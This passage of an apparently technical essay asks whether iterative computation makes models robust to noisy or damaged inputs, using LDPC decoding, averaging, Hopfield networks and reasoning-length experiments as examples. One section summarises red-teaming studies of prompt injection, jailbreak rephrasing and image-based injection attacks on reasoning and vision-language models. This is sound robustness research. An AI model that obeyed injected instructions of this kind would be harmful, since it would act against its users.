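An answer can become more robust while the error in the state grows, provided that the margin grows faster. Take the loop $z_{k+1} = 0.5\,z_k + x$, starting from 0, with a decoder that outputs "yes" for any state above 5. The correct input is 3 and the perturbed input is 2.8:

| Iterations | Clean state | Perturbed state | Gap | Clean margin | Perturbed answer |
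|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.25 | 4.90 | 0.35 | 0.25 | no |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.25 | 0.38 | 0.63 | yes |
| 5 | 5.81 | 5.43 | 0.39 | 0.81 | yes |
| Limit | 6 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 1 | yes |

The fourth iteration corrects the perturbed answer even though the gap between the runs widens.

The margin condition that Viakhirev and colleagues proved for a single run extends to this case. If the gap between the clean and perturbed states plus the longer of their two remaining paths is smaller than the clean margin, the triangle inequality guarantees that both runs keep the clean answer from then on. In the example, this holds from the fifth iteration. With the earlier input of 2.4, no number of iterations would help.

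This benefit comes from finishing the computation, so it ends when the loop settles. RD-VLA had nearly reached its best success rate on clean images after 8 iterations, so running it longer would probably widen its margins very little.

### Redundant input and a correcting update

A loop can re-read a damaged input at every iteration and still recover the right answer, as in the decoding of some error-correcting codes. A low-density parity-check code adds bits to a message so that certain small groups of bits always contain an even number of ones. In a (3,6) code, each bit belongs to three groups and each group contains six bits, which makes half of the transmitted bits redundant. On an erasure channel, each bit goes missing with probability $e$, and the receiver can tell which ones are missing.

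The decoder passes messages back and forth between bits and groups. A group determines a missing bit whenever its other five bits are available. Let $x$ be the probability that a message from a bit to a group is still blank. The group then fails to help with probability $1 - (1-x)^5$, the chance that at least one of the other five messages is blank. As *Asymptotically Regular LDPC Codes with Linear Distance Growth* (2010) explains, a bit's message stays blank only if the channel erased the bit and all its other groups failed too. Each bit has two other groups, so one iteration gives

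$$x' = e\left(1 - (1-x)^5\right)^2.$$

With $e = 0.3$, the blank rate falls from 0.300 to 0.208, 0.142, 0.086, 0.039 and 0.010, and then to zero. With $e = 0.5$, it stalls near 0.45. *The Asymptotic Bit Error Probability of LDPC Codes* (2008) puts the threshold between these outcomes at 0.42944, and *Complexity-Aware Scheduling for an LDPC Encoded C-RAN Uplink* (2017) plots the recursion on both sides of it. At $e = 0.429$, the blank rate eventually reaches zero, while at 0.43 it stalls near 0.275.

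This is consistent with the formula for input sensitivity. The derivative of the update with respect to $e$ is $(1 - (1-x)^5)^2$, which is large at first but zero when $x = 0$, so the input Jacobian vanishes at the right answer. The channel's gaps are still in the input but no longer affect the result, because the decoder has filled them from other bits.

The result has limits. *A Class of LDPC Erasure Distributions with Closed-Form Threshold Expression* (2007) defines the threshold for codes whose length tends to infinity, so a short code can fail at erasure rates below it. The recursion also assumes random erasures. An attacker could choose erasures that leave every affected group missing at least two bits, and none of those bits could then be restored. Finally, the receiver can identify the missing bits, but nothing in a noisy image marks which pixels are wrong.

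Redundancy also seems to matter in language models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped neighbouring letters in one word out of ten. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 8 points on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, but by 28 points on the maths problems of GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model can recover the damaged evidence from elsewhere in the prompt. A passage often repeats its main facts, but a maths problem may give each number only once.

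A correcting update may also have to repair both content and attention. Typing errors split words into unusual fragments, which changes the content the model receives and how it distributes its attention. In the same Llama model, restoring the original content recovered 56 per cent of the accuracy lost on GSM8K, and restoring both content and attention recovered 71 per cent. Restoring only the attention made accuracy worse, because the model then attended closely to the wrong content.

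### Fresh noise at each look

Averaging removes noise that changes between measurements. Suppose a loop receives a new measurement $x_k$ at each iteration, equal to the correct input plus independent noise, and updates its state with

$$z_{k+1} = a z_k + (1-a)\,x_k.$$

Noise from $j$ iterations ago has the weight $(1-a)a^j$. Variances of independent noise add, so in the long run the state's variance is the variance of one measurement times

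$$(1-a)^2\,(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots) = \frac{1-a}{1+a}.$$

With $a = 0.9$ this is 1/19, which reduces the typical error to 23 per cent of its original size. If the loop starts from its first measurement, the typical error falls to 44 per cent after 10 measurements and close to 23 per cent after 30. But because the weights add up to one, the loop does not reduce an error that is the same in every measurement.

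Huginn and RD-VLA encode their input once before the loop begins, so extra iterations give them no new measurements. A robot could average over successive camera frames, but the scene changes as it moves. Randomly altering the same image also gives varied measurements. In their CLIP-based defence, Liu and colleagues gave more weight to altered copies whose features were similar to those of the others. Under an attack of 4/255, the defence's accuracy with 8, 16 and 32 copies differed by no more than 1.1 points, so nearly all of the gain over a single copy came from the first eight. This is the expected result if averaging quickly removed the damage that varied between copies and left the damage they shared.

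### A fixed set of possible answers

A loop can remove small errors completely if only certain answers are possible. The carry loop

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - 0.1\,\sin(2\pi z_k)$$

has a stable fixed point at every whole number. If the correct input is 3 and an error turns it into 3.2, the state moves to 3.105, 3.044, 3.017 and 3.006. Near a whole number, each iteration shrinks the error to about 37 per cent of its size.

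If 3.2 was the correct input, the loop destroys useful detail, so it would be a poor way to control the length of a robot's movement. Like the earlier tanh loop, the loop also enlarges differences near the boundaries between basins. Re-reading the input at each iteration would preserve some detail but also some of the error, because each update would pull the state back towards 3.2.

Associative memories apply the same principle to whole patterns. In a common form of the network that John Hopfield described in 1982, each unit is either +1 or −1. Suppose a network of 100 units stores one pattern, $p$, and updates its state $z$ to $z' = \text{sign}(p\,(p \cdot z)/100)$. If 30 units start with the wrong sign, $p \cdot z$ is 70 − 30 = 40, which is positive, so one update restores the pattern. If 70 units are wrong, the product is −40 and the network produces the opposite pattern. Networks that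 store several patterns may need more iterations, because the patterns interfere with one another.

These memories therefore protect an answer only if the input starts the state in the right basin.

### Rounding to written symbols

Written reasoning has something like fixed points, because each step ends with a choice from a finite vocabulary. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) argues that this choice removes small internal errors. If noise changes the token scores but not which token scores highest, the model writes the same token as it would without noise, and the next step starts without the error. The paper's theorem for written reasoning covers only noise too small to change any token, so it holds almost by definition.

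A choice can withstand more noise when the model is more confident in it. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a logit at least 4.6 higher than any other token's, while a probability of 0.6 guarantees a lead of only 0.4.

Latent reasoning has no such rounding. Zou and colleagues consider a loop that multiplies the existing error by $L$ at each step and adds fresh, independent noise. After $M$ steps, the average squared error is

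$$\frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}$$

times the amount from one step. Over six steps, this factor is 3.8 for $L = 0.9$ and 10.2 for $L = 1.1$. They state it as an exact value, but if $L$ is a Lipschitz constant it is an upper bound, because most errors grow by less than the worst case. When $L$ is below one, the factor also levels off, at 5.3 for $L = 0.9$.

One experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to compare written reasoning with Coconut, a method that feeds a model's hidden state back in as its next input instead of a written token. On maths problems, written reasoning kept its accuracy until the noise reached a threshold and then failed sharply, while Coconut began losing accuracy at the smallest noise level. However, the noise was added to Coconut's hidden states but to the written model's states just before the output. Attention passes information from most of an earlier token's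 hidden states to later tokens, but it probably doesn't pass on noise added just before the output. The comparison may therefore make written reasoning look more robust than it is.

Mixing written and latent reasoning also seems to help. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes VITAL, a method that writes out some of its reasoning, particularly numbers, and keeps the rest latent. In a model with about a billion parameters, noise in the hidden states reduced VITAL's accuracy on maths problems less than Coconut's. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) similarly proposes replacing continuous latent states with discrete latent tokens, partly because local errors can accumulate in the continuous ones.

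Choosing a token also discards alternatives. In the results that Zou and colleagues cite, written reasoning scored higher than Coconut on GSM8K (42.9 per cent to 34.1). But Coconut scored much higher on ProsQA (97.0 per cent to 77.5), which requires searching through many possible chains of facts.

All these experiments add noise to the model's state, but a typing error in the question stays in the prompt. Rounding the state doesn't remove that error, and every later token can still attend to it.

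### Does longer written reasoning withstand a bad prompt?

The best evidence that more computation can counter a hostile input comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini on arithmetic questions. Each prompt included an instruction to ignore the text between two tags. The attacker could write anything there, such as many worked examples that all gave the answer 42. For any fixed strength of this attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In some cases it first rose, apparently because a model that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's pattern.

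Longer reasoning also helped when a web page contained hostile instructions. Human attackers needed 11.0 attempts on average to break o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between all took about 16. But longer reasoning hardly helped when an automated attacker could rephrase a harmful request until it was unclear whether answering would break the rules.

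In the arithmetic test, the original question is intact and tags mark the hostile text, much as an erasure channel marks missing bits. The model therefore has all the information it needs to answer correctly and a rule for ignoring the rest. Zaremba and colleagues say that reasoning can make a model safer only if the model can separate the parts of its prompt.

In an attacked photograph, the perturbation is in the same pixels as the object. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that longer reasoning only reduced the success rate of one set of image attacks on a version of o1 from 46 to 39 per cent. The paper proposes that extra computation helps more when a model's training has prepared it for the kind of damage in its input.

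To test this, they told three vision-language models to disregard any text in an image, then ran a PGD attack to make the models repeat the text. The table gives the attacker's loss after 100 steps, where a higher number means a less successful attack:

| Training on attacked images | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Some | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Extensive | 13.5 | 21.2 |

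Only the most robust model clearly benefited from the instruction. After 300 steps, it made almost no difference to the model with some training. McDonald and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did little to make a 20-billion-parameter model more robust until they retrained its image encoder on attacked images. This suggests making the encoder robust before adding iterations to a policy like RD-VLA.

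Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the text experiments on 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With larger budgets, the share of hostile instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 per cent, but resistance to openly harmful requests barely changed in any model. When the researchers judged the reasoning text instead of the final answer, robustness fell as the budget grew. R1-Qwen-14B's score against hostile instructions dropped from about 90 to below 20 per cent.

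One proposed explanation is that each additional token is another chance to write something forbidden. If the risk were 0.0001 per token, the total risk would be about 1 per cent over 100 tokens and 80 per cent over 16,000. Whether this matters depends on who can read the reasoning and whether the model can act during it, such as by using tools.

Results from 2026 are less encouraging for ordinary errors. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with typing errors, missing short words and extra spaces. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off and on. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

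| Test | Without written reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, altered words (Romanou and colleagues) | 2.79 | 2.38 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong neighbouring key (Zhu and colleagues) | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4, swapped letters (Zhu and colleagues) | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Reasoning helped Claude only slightly and made GPT-5.4 more fragile, even though GPT-5.4's accuracy on clean prompts was almost the same with and without reasoning. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) suggests one reason. In its tests of models that use software tools, reasoning models often treated noise as a meaningful signal and built an argument around it. The paper attributes this to training data from which developers had removed such noise.

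Longer reasoning may also change too little to correct an early mistake. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) cut off the reasoning of four open models at various points and sampled new endings. After the first 20 per cent of the reasoning, the decision to refuse or comply rarely changed. Turning reasoning on altered a model's usual decision for at most 30 per cent of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more often when the models could reason for longer.

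Longer written reasoning therefore seems to help mainly when the prompt still contains a readable version of the task and a clear rule for rejecting everything else. A prompt with a mistyped number usually contains neither.

### Training against input sensitivity

A training penalty could target the settled loop's response to noise directly. For each training example, one would run the loop on the clean input, $x$, and on a copy with noise, $\delta$, from the same starting state. The penalty would be the squared distance between the two settled states, $\|z^*(x+\delta) - z^*(x)\|^2$. For small independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, this averages about $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared entries of

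$$S_\infty = (I - J_z)^{-1}J_x.$$

Such a penalty acts on both Jacobians. In the one-number loop it equals $\sigma^2 b^2/(1-a)^2$, so lowering $a$ while raising $b$ to compensate would not reduce the penalty. That change could still reduce the last-step and spectral-radius penalties described earlier.

The noise has to be a kind of variation that should not change the answer. In the earlier loop, $z_{k+1} = 0.9\,z_k + u + cv$, noise in $v$ gives a penalty of $100c^2\sigma^2$, which pushes $c$ to zero without changing the correct response to $u$. Noise in $u$ would penalise the correct response as well. If its variance were a quarter of that of $u$, the response with the smallest average squared error would be 8 instead of the correct 10.

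TRADES, which applies a similar penalty to a model's predictions, made a DEQ only slightly more robust. A penalty on the settled state could also reduce sensitivity at every iteration without making it fall as the iterations increase. Extra iterations would reduce the error only if the early states remained more sensitive than the settled one.

### An experiment to test an architecture

A suitable task would let the experimenter change the redundancy of the input without changing the answer. For example, the model could receive a string of 32 bits and report whether the number of ones is odd. Each bit would have five slots, filled with one, three or five copies and otherwise left blank, so that the input stayed the same size. Each copy would independently have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. A majority vote would then get a bit wrong 1 per cent of the time with one copy, 0.03 per cent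 with three and 0.001 per cent with five, and the loop could be judged against these rates.

The experimenter would train versions of the architecture with and without noise, then run each for anywhere from one iteration to several times the number used in training. Each clean input would be paired with a noisy version, and both would start from the same random state. After every iteration, the experimenter would record the distance between the two latent states, the clean margin, and how often the noise changes the answer. In a third run, the experimenter would flip every copy of one bit in the clean input, which changes the correct answer. If the distance between this run and the clean run also shrinks to zero, the loop is erasing information as well as noise.

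| Condition | What to compare | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overreacting first guess | a start computed from the input and a random start | the distance caused by noise does not fall below its starting value |
| Close calls | early and late iterations | the margin grows no faster than the distance |
| Redundant input | one copy and five copies | extra iterations correct no more errors with five copies than with one |
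| Fresh noise | noise redrawn at every iteration and noise held fixed | redrawn noise does as much damage as fixed noise |
| Fixed set of answers | small and large errors | small errors persist, or meaningful changes disappear too |
| Penalised sensitivity | training with and without the penalty | the response to meaningful changes shrinks as much as the response to noise |

Redrawing the noise requires running the encoder at every iteration, so the version with fixed noise should do the same. The comparison also needs a network without a loop, trained on the same noisy data and with about the same amount of computation. If that network corrects as many errors, the redundancy is useful, but repetition does not explain the correction. To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, the experimenter should compare iteration counts only on strings that the model solves without noise at every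 count tested.

The strongest evidence against an architecture would be a loop that converges on noisy inputs and solves the clean strings, but makes as many errors on the noisy inputs after its last iteration as after the first iteration that solves the clean strings. The errors would have to persist even when the input contains five copies of every bit.
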